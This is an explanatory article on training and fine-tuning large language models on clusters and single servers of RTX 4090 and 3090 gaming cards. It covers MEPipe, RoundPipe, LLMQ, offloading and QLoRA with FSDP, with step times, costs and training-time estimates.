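When Lai and colleagues went from 32 to 64 cards with the 20-billion-parameter model, speed per card fell by only 3.3%, but they also doubled the batch, so each card had as much work per step as before. A real training run cannot keep doing this, because beyond some size a larger batch stops helping the model learn. Lai and colleagues expected Merak to keep its advantage on larger clusters but had no more cards to test this.

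### How MEPipe works

At the EuroSys conference in 2025, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI presented MEPipe, which addresses a memory problem in pipeline training. In the usual schedule, each card alternates between forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. Before its first backward pass, the first card in an eight-stage pipeline runs eight sequences forward and must keep the activations of all eight. It holds only an eighth of the layers, so the total equals the activations of one sequence through the whole model. With sixteen stages, the card would hold half as many layers but keep activations for twice as many sequences, so a longer pipeline doesn't reduce its peak activation memory.

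For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of a 4,096-token sequence would take up about 17 GB of an RTX 4090's 24 GB. Recomputation would remove about 90% of this but would require extra arithmetic. MEPipe reduces activation memory in three steps, without recomputation.

#### Cutting each sequence into slices

MEPipe cuts every sequence into equal slices and sends them through the pipeline one after another. In the test with a 13-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 4,096 tokens became four slices of 1,024. This works because each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it. To compute attention for the second slice, a card needs results from the first slice called keys and values, which are already in its memory because it processed that slice too.

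MEPipe's slicing adds no traffic between cards. Context parallelism, an older method, also divides sequences, but it puts the pieces on different cards, which then have to exchange keys and values in every layer.

Slicing also shortens the wait at the start and end of a step, because the next card can begin after one slice instead of a whole sequence. If each sequence has s slices, the idle share becomes:

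(S − 1) / (M × s + S − 1)

With eight stages, 16 sequences per pipeline and four slices, this gives 7/71, or 10%, compared with 30% without slices.

#### Interleaving forward and backward passes

TeraPipe, an earlier system that also used slices, ran the forward passes for the entire batch before any backward pass, so the cards had to store activations for every sequence. MEPipe starts the backward pass for a sequence as soon as its last slice has gone through the final card. The backward pass runs from the last slice to the first, because the gradients of early slices depend on later ones. The cards then alternate between a forward pass for one slice and a backward pass for another, and each backward pass frees memory.

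With eight stages and four slices, the first card holds at most 11 slices. For each slice, it stores 1/32 of a full sequence's activations, so its peak is 11/32 of what the usual schedule requires, or about two thirds less. If that is still too much memory, MEPipe can delay some forward passes. In one four-stage example, this halved the memory but increased idle time by half.

#### Delaying the weight gradients

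In the backward pass, a card computes the gradients of the activations and of the weights. The previous card in the pipeline is waiting for the activation gradients, but the weight gradients are not needed until the end of the step. MEPipe sends the activation gradients on immediately and queues the computation of the weight gradients as separate matrix multiplications, which the card works through whenever it would otherwise be idle.

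Later slices take longer because their tokens have to be compared with more earlier text. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096-token sequences, these comparisons are under 10% of the arithmetic, so the queued work can also fill the resulting gaps. Sun and colleagues say sequences above 128,000 tokens would probably need slices of unequal length.

Delaying the work requires keeping some activations for longer, which is easiest on the later cards because they have spare memory. In the 13-billion-parameter test, the delay made training 9.4% faster.

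GPUs are less efficient on small matrices, which limits how finely MEPipe can usefully slice. Going from one slice to eight reduced the speed of each layer by 12.6%.

### Results on 64 RTX 4090s

Sun and colleagues tested MEPipe on eight servers with eight RTX 4090s each, connected by 100 Gb/s InfiniBand. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and a batch of 128 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. They ran each test for 100 steps and reported the average of the last ten.

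They removed two layers from every model to make room for the embedding and output layers, so that the model would divide evenly among the cards. The tested models were therefore about 4% to 6% smaller than the sizes in their names.

For comparison, the same models were timed on 32 A100s in four servers with NVLink and 800 Gb/s InfiniBand. The speeds in this table are per card.

| Model | Step time, 64 RTX 4090s | Step time, 32 A100s | TFLOP/s, RTX 4090 | TFLOP/s, A100 |
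|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.17 s | 3.22 s | 111.7 | 220.4 |
| Llama 13B | 5.85 s | 6.13 s | 116.0 | 221.4 |
| Llama 34B | 17.04 s | 16.17 s | 101.5 | 213.9 |

Two 4090s did about as much work as one A100. The gaming cluster was slightly faster on the two smaller models and 5% slower on the largest. Most of the gap between the cards comes from their arithmetic rather than the slow links, because the 4090's peak with 32-bit accumulation is only 53% of the A100's. Sun and colleagues report 35% MFU for the 13-billion-parameter model, calculated from the 4090's higher peak with 16-bit accumulation. They suggest that rewriting the matrix code could speed up the cards, but they kept 32-bit accumulation in these tests to protect the model's ability to learn.

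MEPipe was 1.09 times as fast as the best of the other pipeline systems for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.36 times as fast for 13 billion and 1.22 times as fast for 34 billion. The gain was smallest at 7 billion, probably because memory is less of a constraint there.

Only one of the systems compared with MEPipe could run at 34 billion parameters, and it needed recomputation. MEPipe used 16 stages and cut each sequence into 16 slices. Each card held 8.5 GB of weights and gradients, 6.4 GB of optimizer values, and temporary buffers, which together left only about 5 GB for activations.

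By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-parameter model split into 32 stages would need about 22 GB per card before activations or buffers, so 34 billion parameters is probably near the limit for this method on 64 cards. A larger cluster would raise the limit somewhat by spreading the optimizer values over more cards.

Sun and colleagues have published their code and data, and Lai and colleagues have published Merak's code, so other groups with similar clusters can check the timings.

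### From step times to training times

Nobody trained these models to completion, but the step times allow an estimate of how long it would take. A batch of 128 sequences with 4,096 tokens each contains 524,288 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion tokens, or about 496,000 steps. At 5.85 seconds per step, that would take 34 days. The table gives the same estimate for the other two models, along with the training compute from the 6ND rule.

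| Model | Tokens | Steps | Days on 64 RTX 4090s | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 140 billion | 267,000 | 10 | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 13B | 260 billion | 496,000 | 34 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Llama 34B | 680 billion | 1,297,000 | 256 | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The estimates assume that the cluster never stops and that every step takes the average time of the ten steps Sun and colleagues measured. Restoring the missing layers would add around 5% to the time for the 13-billion-parameter model. But a real run could use a batch of 1,024 sequences, as Sun and colleagues say Llama 2 did. This would cut the idle share from 10% to about 1% and save up to 9% of the time. The estimate of 34 days is therefore reasonable if the hardware works perfectly.

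A university could plausibly wait 34 days for a 13-billion-parameter model, which would be more than six times the size of Puro-2B and use about 20% more training compute. However, it would be trained on far less text. Training it on the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Puro-2B would take the same cluster about 181 days.

The 34-billion-parameter run would use roughly eight times Puro-2B's compute and take more than eight months. Finishing it sooner would require more cards, and the experiments provide much less evidence about larger clusters.

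### Imitating clusters of 1,024 and 2,048 cards

Sun and colleagues could not test more than 64 cards, so they imitated larger clusters by shrinking the batch. A batch of 64 sequences on 64 cards gives each card one sequence, the same as a batch of 1,024 on 1,024 cards. If the larger cluster's batch stays at 1,024, a batch of 32 on 64 cards imitates 2,048 cards, and the standard batch of 128 imitates 512.

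Shrinking the batch reproduces the shortage of work in each pipeline that occurs on large clusters. MEPipe's advantage over the other systems grew from 1.36 times at 128 sequences to 1.49 at 64 and 1.68 at 32. (The last figure appears as 1.86 in one part of the paper, but as 1.68 in the abstract and the chart of step times.) At 32 sequences, the best competing system took 3.2 seconds per step, so MEPipe took about 1.9, which makes each card about 23% slower than it was with MEPipe at 128 sequences.

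At that rate, 2,048 cards could train the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens in about 33 hours. But the imitation leaves out most of what changes when a cluster grows. The 64 cards held eight copies of the model, while 2,048 would hold 256. A common way to combine gradients is to arrange the copies in a ring and pass pieces of the gradients around it. Each card would send only 14% more data, but the number of successive transfers would rise from 14 to 510. A single slow card or congested switch could delay the whole ring. The network would also need several layers of switches, and traffic between distant servers would compete for the same links.

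Puro-2B offers a partial check on MEPipe's method of imitating larger clusters. Luo, Cui and colleagues, whose group includes two of MEPipe's authors, actually quadrupled the number of cards while keeping the batch fixed, and speed per card fell by 19%. In MEPipe's imitation of a four-fold increase, from 512 cards to 2,048, it fell by 23%. The similar figures are mildly encouraging for the method, although Puro-2B was a much smaller model on a faster network and the test stopped at 96 cards.

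None of the later experiments described here used more than these 96 cards, though larger tests may exist. Luo, Gao and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 system RoundPipe on servers of eight cards.

### Cost and power

Sun and colleagues claim that the 64 RTX 4090s are 2.5 times as cost-effective as A100s. They price a server with eight 4090s at $30,000 and one with eight A100s at $150,000. At those prices, the gaming cluster's eight servers would cost $240,000, against $600,000 for four A100 servers of about the same total speed. The server prices do not account for differences between the two clusters' networks.

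The gaming cards use more electricity for the same work. At their rated power, 64 RTX 4090s draw 28.8 kW and 32 A100s draw 12.8 kW, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Sun and colleagues calculate that at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100s' lower electricity bill would take about 24 years to make up for their higher price. For a government with a large budget, the extra power may matter more than the cost, because a larger cluster needs a larger electricity supply and more cooling.

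### Failures and unstable training

A hundred steps of the 13-billion-parameter model take about ten minutes, which is too short to measure reliability. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate that a cluster of a thousand 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to hardware failures. They start from Meta's log of training OPT-175B, in which about a thousand A100s had a failure every 12 hours on average. They combine this with research on keeping recent copies of the training state in the servers' main memory, which allows a run to restart within minutes.

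The 5% leaves room for error because it allows 36 minutes of lost time per failure, several times what a quick restart should need. Even if the gaming cards failed five times as often as A100s, the loss would stay under 5% as long as each failure wasted no more than seven minutes. The bigger weakness is that the failure rate comes from A100s, which are built for continuous use in servers. Sun and colleagues offer no measurements of how often 4090s fail under months of full load. The estimate also assumes that a spare card is available and that the software detects each fault. An undetected fault that produces wrong numbers could do more damage than one that stops the card.

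At the A100 failure rate, a 64-card cluster would have a failure about every eight days. The 34-day run would be interrupted around four times and the 256-day run around 33 times. That many interruptions looks manageable for a competent team, but these figures are extrapolated from the A100 rate.

The experiments also did not test whether the models would learn properly. There is a good argument that they would, since neither Merak nor MEPipe uses outdated weights or drops any gradients. Both mainly change the order of the calculations, so the results should match ordinary training apart from rounding and software errors. Lai and colleagues explicitly rely on this argument and compare only speeds.

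Sun and colleagues warn that training in FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, is prone to overflow, where a value becomes too large to represent, and underflow, where a small value is rounded to zero. These problems may not appear until many thousands of steps into training, so a test of 100 steps would be unlikely to catch them. Developers can reduce the risk by adding normalization steps to the model or scaling down some of its gradients. They can also use BF16, which has a much wider range. Luo, Cui and colleagues used it for the parts of Puro-2B that did not run in 8 bits.

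## Training whole models on a single server

The clusters of 64 cards kept the entire training state in the cards' own memory, but a single server can't do this for models of the same size. Eight RTX 4090s have 192 GB in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 12-billion-parameter model would fill all of it, leaving no room for activations. Researchers with only one server therefore offload data to its main memory, which costs less per gigabyte and can reach a terabyte or more. They have used this method to update every weight of a 32-billion-parameter model on four gaming cards. Most of these experiments are fine-tuning runs or speed tests.

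### Offloading step by step

In MegaTrain, a system that Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, describe in detail, the GPU holds only the layers it is working on. A training step has three parts:

1. **Forward pass.** The first layer's 16-bit weights travel over PCIe into a buffer on the GPU. While the GPU computes that layer, the second layer's weights travel into another buffer. The GPU then discards the first layer's weights and moves on. It saves activations only once every few layers.
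2. **Backward pass.** The weights travel to the GPU again, starting with the last group of layers. The GPU recomputes the missing activations, computes each layer's gradients and sends them back to main memory.
3. **Update.** The CPU runs Adam on the weights and averages in main memory.

The CPU runs the Adam update because this step needs little arithmetic but a lot of data. Sending the weights and both of Adam's running averages to the GPU and back would take longer than the calculation.

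The GPU memory needed for weights now depends on the size of a layer, not the number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers (7.6 to 43 billion parameters), the memory set aside for its layers stayed at 3.83 GB and speed fell by 20%. They ran the test on a GH200, a data-centre chip with a much faster link to main memory than a gaming card. On the same chip, removing the second buffer cut speed by 31% because the GPU then had to wait for weights.

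A gaming GPU can also sit idle because the batch is too small. Transferring a layer's weights and gradients takes the same time at any batch size, while the amount of computation grows with the batch. Yang and Wen (2026) measured this in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, using one RTX 4090, a 14-billion-parameter model and sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 16 sequences per batch, the backward pass through a layer took 170 milliseconds, while returning the gradients and updating the weights took 197 milliseconds. With 32 sequences, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds and the transfer and update took 220, so the GPU had enough computation to stay busy in the meantime.

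This overlap requires the CPU to update each layer as soon as its gradients arrive, as Yang and Wen's SlideFormer does. ZeRO-Offload, an older and widely used system, leaves the GPU idle during the update. When Yang and Wen fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 4090, SlideFormer was 1.4 to about 6 times as fast as the existing systems they tested.

### Several cards and one main memory

Adding cards to a server multiplies its arithmetic speed, but the cards share the same CPU and main memory. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this sharing on a server with A800s, a version of the A100 with slower NVLink. A card loading weights alone received converted weights from main memory at 15.6 GB/s, but when two cards loaded at once, each received 8.7 GB/s.

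Communication between the cards can take even more time. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite the 2023 paper on Mobius, an earlier offloading system, for the finding that DeepSpeed spent about 70% of its time communicating on consumer servers.

Mobius uses a pipeline instead of DeepSpeed's sharding. Each card handles certain blocks of layers and loads them from main memory when it needs to run them. This reduces traffic between cards but not the pipeline's idle time.

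The 70% figure therefore applies to one way of dividing the work, with the software of the time. LLMQ also shards the model but loses far less time, because its developers rewrote the exchanges for gaming cards.

### LLMQ on four RTX 4090s

For *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) wrote their training software from scratch in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. They measured these speeds in tokens per second, with about 500,000 tokens per update. The L40S is a server card with 48 GB of memory.

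| Parameters | 1 RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4 RTX 4090s, 8-bit | 4 RTX 4090s, 16-bit | 4 L40S, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20,000 | 71,000 | 52,000 | 81,000 |
| 3 billion | 10,600 | 38,000 | 26,000 | 45,000 |
| 7 billion | 4,300 | 16,500 | 10,900 | 21,000 |
| 14 billion | 2,000 | 7,800 | 5,200 | 10,000 |
| 32 billion | not reported | 3,400 | 2,200 | 4,200 |

Four cards train the 14-billion-parameter model 3.9 times as fast as one, so each card loses very little speed by sharing a server. The L40S cards are only 14% to 28% faster than the 4090s in these 8-bit tests. Schultheis and Alistarh suspect that heat or power limits slowed the L40S cards.

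#### 8-bit arithmetic

LLMQ runs the large matrix multiplications inside each layer in 8 bits and keeps attention, the output layer and the running sums of gradients in 16 bits. It uses one scale per matrix, chosen so that the largest entry just fits the 8-bit range. This is simpler than the scheme for Puro-2B, which had a separate scale for each small block. On four cards, 8-bit arithmetic speeds up the two largest models by 50% and 54%. The speedup is less than double because some of the work stays in 16 bits and converting the numbers takes time.

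LLMQ can also store the weights and Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32. Ordinary rounding would then erase many small updates, so the software rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. With 16-bit storage, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 54 GB of main memory, and Schultheis and Alistarh trained one on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti at 1,400 tokens per second. The memory savings come partly from the lower precision, so ordinary training with 32-bit optimizer values would need more memory.

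#### Offloading only what does not fit

On a single RTX 4090, LLMQ keeps everything for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the card. For 3 billion parameters, it moves Adam's averages and the master copy of the weights to main memory. For 7 billion, it also moves the working weights and the saved layer inputs, and for 14 billion, it moves the gradients as well.

Unlike MegaTrain, LLMQ runs the optimizer on the GPU and streams the stored values through it. This adds little time because updates are infrequent. At 2,000 tokens per second, the 14-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds per update. Moving its weights and averages, which total 84 GB in 16-bit form, takes about three seconds in each direction over PCIe 4.0.

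#### Communication without direct transfers

NVIDIA's driver makes gaming cards exchange data through main memory. LLMQ takes some advantage of this by keeping the weights there. After an update, each card writes its slice of the new weights to main memory, and all cards read the layers from there until the next update. This adds no traffic during the forward and backward passes, because the data would have to pass through main memory anyway.

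The other change is that LLMQ moves data between GPUs with their copy engines, separate units that only move data, instead of NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for these exchanges. Schultheis and Alistarh found that NCCL used the PCIe links poorly on these cards. It also occupies some of the cores that do the arithmetic. The copy engines can handle all of the weight collection, since it only involves copying. Gradients also need to be added up, so the copy engines first swap the pieces while the cores work on the next layer, and the cores add them afterwards.

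With NCCL, the four 4090s trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Using copy engines for the weights raised this to 6,300, and using them for the gradients as well raised it to 7,800. On the L40S cards, which can exchange data directly, the same change raised throughput by only 4%. Copy engines therefore avoid a good part of the penalty from NVIDIA's restriction without a modified driver.

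#### Evidence that the models learn

Schultheis and Alistarh also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from random weights on four 4090s, once on 10 billion tokens and once on 30 billion. On the shorter run, the better of two 8-bit formats followed the 16-bit version closely. They did the longer run only in 8 bits because of the time it took. At the measured speed, 30 billion tokens take about five days.

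Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the GSM8K math problems, which took about half an hour on one card. The model's score without worked examples in the prompt rose from 6% to about 36%, with little difference between 8-bit and 16-bit training. The runs are useful checks on the software, but they are short, and Schultheis and Alistarh warn that low-precision training sometimes breaks down only in longer runs.

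### RoundPipe on eight RTX 4090s

Luo, Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua kept the pipeline but removed the rule that each card must always compute the same layers. That rule makes sense when the weights stay on the card, but offloading copies them from main memory for every pass, so they can go to whichever card is free.

RoundPipe deals out the stages of the model to the cards in turn, first the forward stages and then the backward ones. When one round of micro-batches ends, the next begins on the next card in line. A layer's backward pass, including recomputation, takes about three times as long as its forward pass, so the software typically puts three layers in a forward stage and one in a backward stage. All stages then take about equally long. With N cards, M micro-batches and S stages in total, the idle share is:

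N(N − 1) / (M × S + N(N − 1))

A model with 32 layers has about 43 such stages. On eight cards with 16 micro-batches, the formula gives 7.5% idle time, compared with 30% for the simple pipeline. Mobius and other systems that give each card several blocks could in theory come close to 7.5%, but they need the same number of blocks on every card, so the slow output layer delays the rest.

Transfers of weights and gradients can also delay the activations that the next stage needs. RoundPipe gives priority to activations and sends the weights and gradients in pieces, in the gaps between activation transfers. For Llama-3.1-8B on one 4090, this made training up to 1.34 times as fast as loading weights without any overlap.

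#### Speed and delayed updates

RoundPipe trained models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on eight RTX 4090s, and was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing system for each model. Part of this gain comes from letting the GPUs work with weights that are one update old. When RoundPipe waits for every update, as ordinary training does, it is 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast.

Luo, Gao and colleagues cite earlier work to claim that a delay of one update does no harm, and they tested only speed and sequence length themselves. The lower range is the safer guide for a long pretraining run, where a small loss of quality would matter a lot.

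#### Comparison with A800s

For every model tested, RoundPipe on eight 4090s also reached at least 76% of the throughput of the best existing system on eight A800s. This is surprisingly high, because a 4090 has only 53% of the A800's peak 16-bit speed. The comparison favors the gaming cards in two ways. First, the A800s were running other software, and on the larger models they were up to 1.47 times as fast with RoundPipe. Second, all systems had to recompute every activation, although the 80 GB A800s could have avoided some of this work on small models.

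Luo, Gao and colleagues price the gaming server at $2.32 an hour and the A800 server at $8.16. Even at 76% of the A800 server's speed, the gaming server would cost 37% as much per token.

#### Main memory and the 235-billion-parameter model

RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of main memory per parameter. The 32-bit weights, gradients and Adam averages take 16 bytes, and separate 16-bit copies of the weights and gradients take the other 4. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the measured minimum was 652 GB. That much memory requires a server, but even a large one costs less than a set of data-centre GPUs.

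RoundPipe fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters that uses about 22 billion of them on each token, on sequences of up to 31,000 tokens. It trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. The fixed weights need no gradients or Adam averages, so the run needed 502 GB of main memory, little more than the 470 GB of the 16-bit weights. Training all the weights would take about 4.7 TB by the 20-byte rule. The run therefore shows that eight gaming cards can adapt a very large model, but it provides little evidence about whether they could train one.

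### Fitting a model and pretraining it

Offloading removes the limit on memory, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 640 billion tokens. On LLMQ's four RTX 4090s, this would take:

640,000,000,000 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 188 million seconds, or about six years.

The same server would need 415 days to train the 14-billion-parameter model and 98 days to train the 7-billion one. Training time grows with the square of the model's size, because a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens and processes them at half the speed. Fine-tuning takes much less time. The server could fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in a little over eight hours.

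Training would take six years because four cards are too few, not because offloading is inefficient. In 16-bit arithmetic, LLMQ's speed for this model works out at about 106 TFLOP/s per card, slightly more than the 101.5 that MEPipe reached for its 34-billion-parameter model on 64 cards.

Finishing in a month would take about 73 such servers, or 290 cards, if connecting them caused no loss of speed. Neither group tested more than one server, though Luo, Gao and colleagues outline how RoundPipe could use several. A rough estimate suggests that the network would slow training. If the servers shared a batch of 4.2 million tokens, as in Llama 2's training, each would compute for about 17 seconds per update. Combining 64 GB of gradients over a 100 Gb/s network would take about 10 seconds. Software could overlap part of this transfer with the backward pass, or a faster network could shorten it,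 but no experiment on gaming cards has shown how well this works at that size.

### Models above 70 billion parameters

Several papers from 2026 report training models with well over 32 billion parameters, usually with more emphasis on size than speed. Yang, Lin and colleagues used SlideDP to fine-tune all the weights of Qwen2.5-72B on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. To avoid congestion at main memory, SlideDP sends each card a different part of a layer where this is faster, and combines the gradients on the GPUs before returning them. Unlike RoundPipe's fastest mode, it finishes every update before using the new weights. With full recomputation, four 4090s at their 16-bit peak could process at most about 1,150 tokens per second for a model this size.

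Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and every token uses only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for instance, uses eight of 256. All the experts still need training state, so training moves much more data per unit of arithmetic than it does for ordinary models. Luo, Gao and colleagues calculate that eight sequences of 2,048 tokens are enough to hide the transfers behind computation for ordinary models, while mixture-of-experts models can need close to a hundred.

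Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, address this by keeping some experts on the GPUs permanently when memory allows. On four RTX 4090s, their system was on average about four times as fast as the offloading version of FSDP2, PyTorch's sharding software. They also trained a 122-billion-parameter model, but on H100s.

Yang and Wen report fine-tuning models with more than 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090, the largest for one gaming card. Main memory becomes the obstacle at this size, since *Horizon-LM* (2026) puts the minimum for a 100-billion-parameter model at 1.2 TB. SlideFormer can move Adam's averages and the activations to solid-state drives, which cuts main memory use by 60% to 80% but reduces speed by as much as 30% to 50%. With these drives, a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory can handle models with up to 90 billion parameters.

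Yang and Wen don't report a speed for the 123-billion-parameter model. Based on its peak compute rate, a 4090 using full recomputation could process at most about 170 tokens per second, and fewer if it had to wait for the drives. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about 16 hours, and pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than 450 years.

*MegaTrain*, by Yuan and colleagues, reports training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, but that was an H200, a data-center GPU, with 1.5 TB of main memory. On an RTX 3090, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 768 tokens per second and a 14-billion-parameter model at 341. At that speed, training the larger model on 280 billion tokens would take 26 years. *LazyTrain* (2026) reports higher speeds than *MegaTrain* on the same type of card, with models of up to 27 billion parameters.

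## Fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on a few 24 GB cards

The training state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, far more than a desktop computer can hold. But in March 2024 the research company Answer.AI announced, in *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), that its software could train a model of that size on a desktop with two RTX 3090s or 4090s. "Training" in the announcement can mean either pretraining or fine-tuning, according to a footnote, and the 70-billion-parameter result was fine-tuning, as the programmer Willison (2024) noted two days later. The software starts from an existing pretrained model, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, and trains only a LoRA adapter, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

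### How LoRA shrinks the training state

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a correction to each matrix W, and the correction has as many numbers as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W fixed and built the correction from two thin matrices:

adapted matrix = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank of the adapter, usually between 8 and 64. B starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

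A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter matrices B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has four matrices of this size and three larger ones of 4,096 by 11,008. Adapters for all seven have 1.25 million weights, compared with 202 million in the layer. Over 32 layers, that comes to 40 million trained weights, whose training state takes 0.64 GB instead of the 112 GB needed to train all the model's weights.

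LoRA also takes less computation than full fine-tuning. The backward pass still carries gradients through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier layers, but it skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, gives the same ratio, about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

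Hu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. This cut memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and raised speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU. The remaining 350 GB is the frozen model, at 2 bytes per weight. LoRA doesn't reduce the memory needed for the frozen model, which is 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### QLoRA and 4-bit storage

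In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced the frozen part to about a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values. The software divides each block of 64 weights by the largest absolute value among them, so that all lie between −1 and 1, then rounds each one to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. The levels lie closer together near zero because pretrained weights roughly follow a normal distribution, with many small values and few large ones.

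For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.05, the software divides a weight of 0.012 by 0.05 to get 0.24, then rounds it to the nearest level, about 0.246. Multiplying that level by 0.05 later gives 0.0123.

Each block must also store its scale, which is 0.05 in this example. A 32-bit scale adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues quantized the scales too, which reduced the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saved about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

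When the GPU reaches a layer in the forward or backward pass, it converts that layer's 4-bit weights to 16 bits, does the multiplication and discards the converted copy. Training updates only the adapter, which stays in 16 bits throughout. Updating the 4-bit weights directly would fail, because nearly every update is smaller than the gap between two adjacent levels and would be lost in rounding.

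With this method, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB professional card in 24 hours. They say ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of that model needs more than 780 GB of memory. They report that a 24 GB consumer card can fine-tune the 33-billion-parameter version in less than 12 hours. The smaller model doesn't quite fit in 24 GB, even with one 512-token sequence at a time, so the software moves optimizer values to main memory whenever the card runs out of space.

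These runs were short because the dataset was small. It had 9,209 conversations, and the 33-billion-parameter run used 30,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 15 million tokens at most.

### The memory needed for 70 billion parameters

At half a byte per weight, 70 billion weights take 35 GB. One 24 GB card cannot hold them, but two cards can hold 17.5 GB each, leaving 6.5 GB free on each.

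Other data quickly fills that space. The scales take about 0.5 GB per card in QLoRA's compressed format. An adapter with 700 million weights, 1% of the model's count, needs another 5.6 GB per card for its training state at 16 bytes per weight. The cards also need room for activations and for the layer they are computing. Dettmers and colleagues list their 65-billion-parameter model at 41 GB, which is more than the simple sum suggests. At the same ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 44 of the 48 GB on two cards.

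The cards must also share the work. A common method at the time put the first layers on one card and the rest on the other, so each sat idle while the other ran. Answer.AI instead used FSDP, PyTorch's sharding library, which stores half of every layer on each card and lets both cards run continuously, each on different text.

### Making sharding work with 4-bit weights

FSDP and QLoRA did not work together at first. *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024) describes the changes that Answer.AI made with Hugging Face and Dettmers.

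FSDP can only split arrays of floating-point numbers, while quantization software usually stores its 4-bit weights as integers. The developers kept the bytes unchanged but labeled them as floating-point numbers, so FSDP treats every four 4-bit weights as one 16-bit number. The label must match the number format that FSDP uses for the rest of the model. Otherwise FSDP converts the data to that format, which turns the packed weights into random values.

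FSDP copies the quantized weights between cards but not the extra information, including the scales, needed to decode them. Each card therefore quantizes the whole model during loading and keeps that information.

Loading the model the ordinary way also needed too much memory, because it would create a full 16-bit copy for each card, or 280 GB for two. The new procedure reads and quantizes one layer at a time. The first card's process keeps the 4-bit weights in main memory, and the other process keeps only the layer shapes and the decoding information. FSDP then distributes the weights across the cards.

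Offloading caused one bug that destroyed the model. The quantization library automatically quantized any weights that moved to the GPU, even if it had already quantized them. The developers added a marker that prevents the software from quantizing weights twice.

The system also saves GPU memory with gradient checkpointing (activation recomputation) and CPU offloading. With offloading, each GPU's 17.5 GB of weights no longer has to stay on the card.

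### Memory use, batch size and speed

Warner and colleagues measured main memory use of just over 128 GB while FSDP was distributing the 70-billion-parameter model, and about 110 GB during training. A desktop with 128 GB is enough if it uses 10 to 20 GB of disk space for the initial peak. Such a computer is affordable, but it has more memory than an ordinary gaming machine.

The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, give an example of fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on two 24 GB cards. Each card processes two sequences of at most 512 tokens, with gradient checkpointing and CPU offloading. The developers had hoped for longer sequences and larger batches, but found that the memory use of the quantization library, bitsandbytes, grew faster than the sequence length, so they added support for a second library, HQQ.

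Schmid later applied the method to Llama 3 70B on four 24 GB cards in *Efficiently fine-tune Llama 3 with PyTorch FSDP and Q-Lora*. His guide lists 22 GB per card and 127 GB of main memory for one sequence of 3,072 tokens. The cards were data-centre A10Gs, so the example confirms how much memory the method needs but not how fast it runs on gaming cards.

Answer.AI postponed publishing benchmarks, and neither of its two posts on the system gives a training speed, but the hardware figures set an upper limit. With recomputation, a LoRA step takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 4 for the first forward pass and the backward pass and 2 for the second forward pass. For the 1,024 tokens on each card in the example, this is 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which would take 6 seconds at an RTX 3090's 16-bit peak. Two cards could process at most about 340 tokens per second.

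Transfers need not lower this by much. Each card has to receive the whole model twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. At 4 bits this is 70 GB, which takes 2.2 seconds over a full-speed PCIe 4.0 connection, and the card can compute during the transfer. With 16-bit weights the transfers would take almost 9 seconds, longer than the arithmetic. The 4-bit format therefore speeds up offloading as well as making the model fit.

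According to the announcement, renting a computer with two 3090s cost about $0.60 an hour. At a third of the maximum training speed, fine-tuning on 73 million tokens would take seven and a half days and cost around $110.

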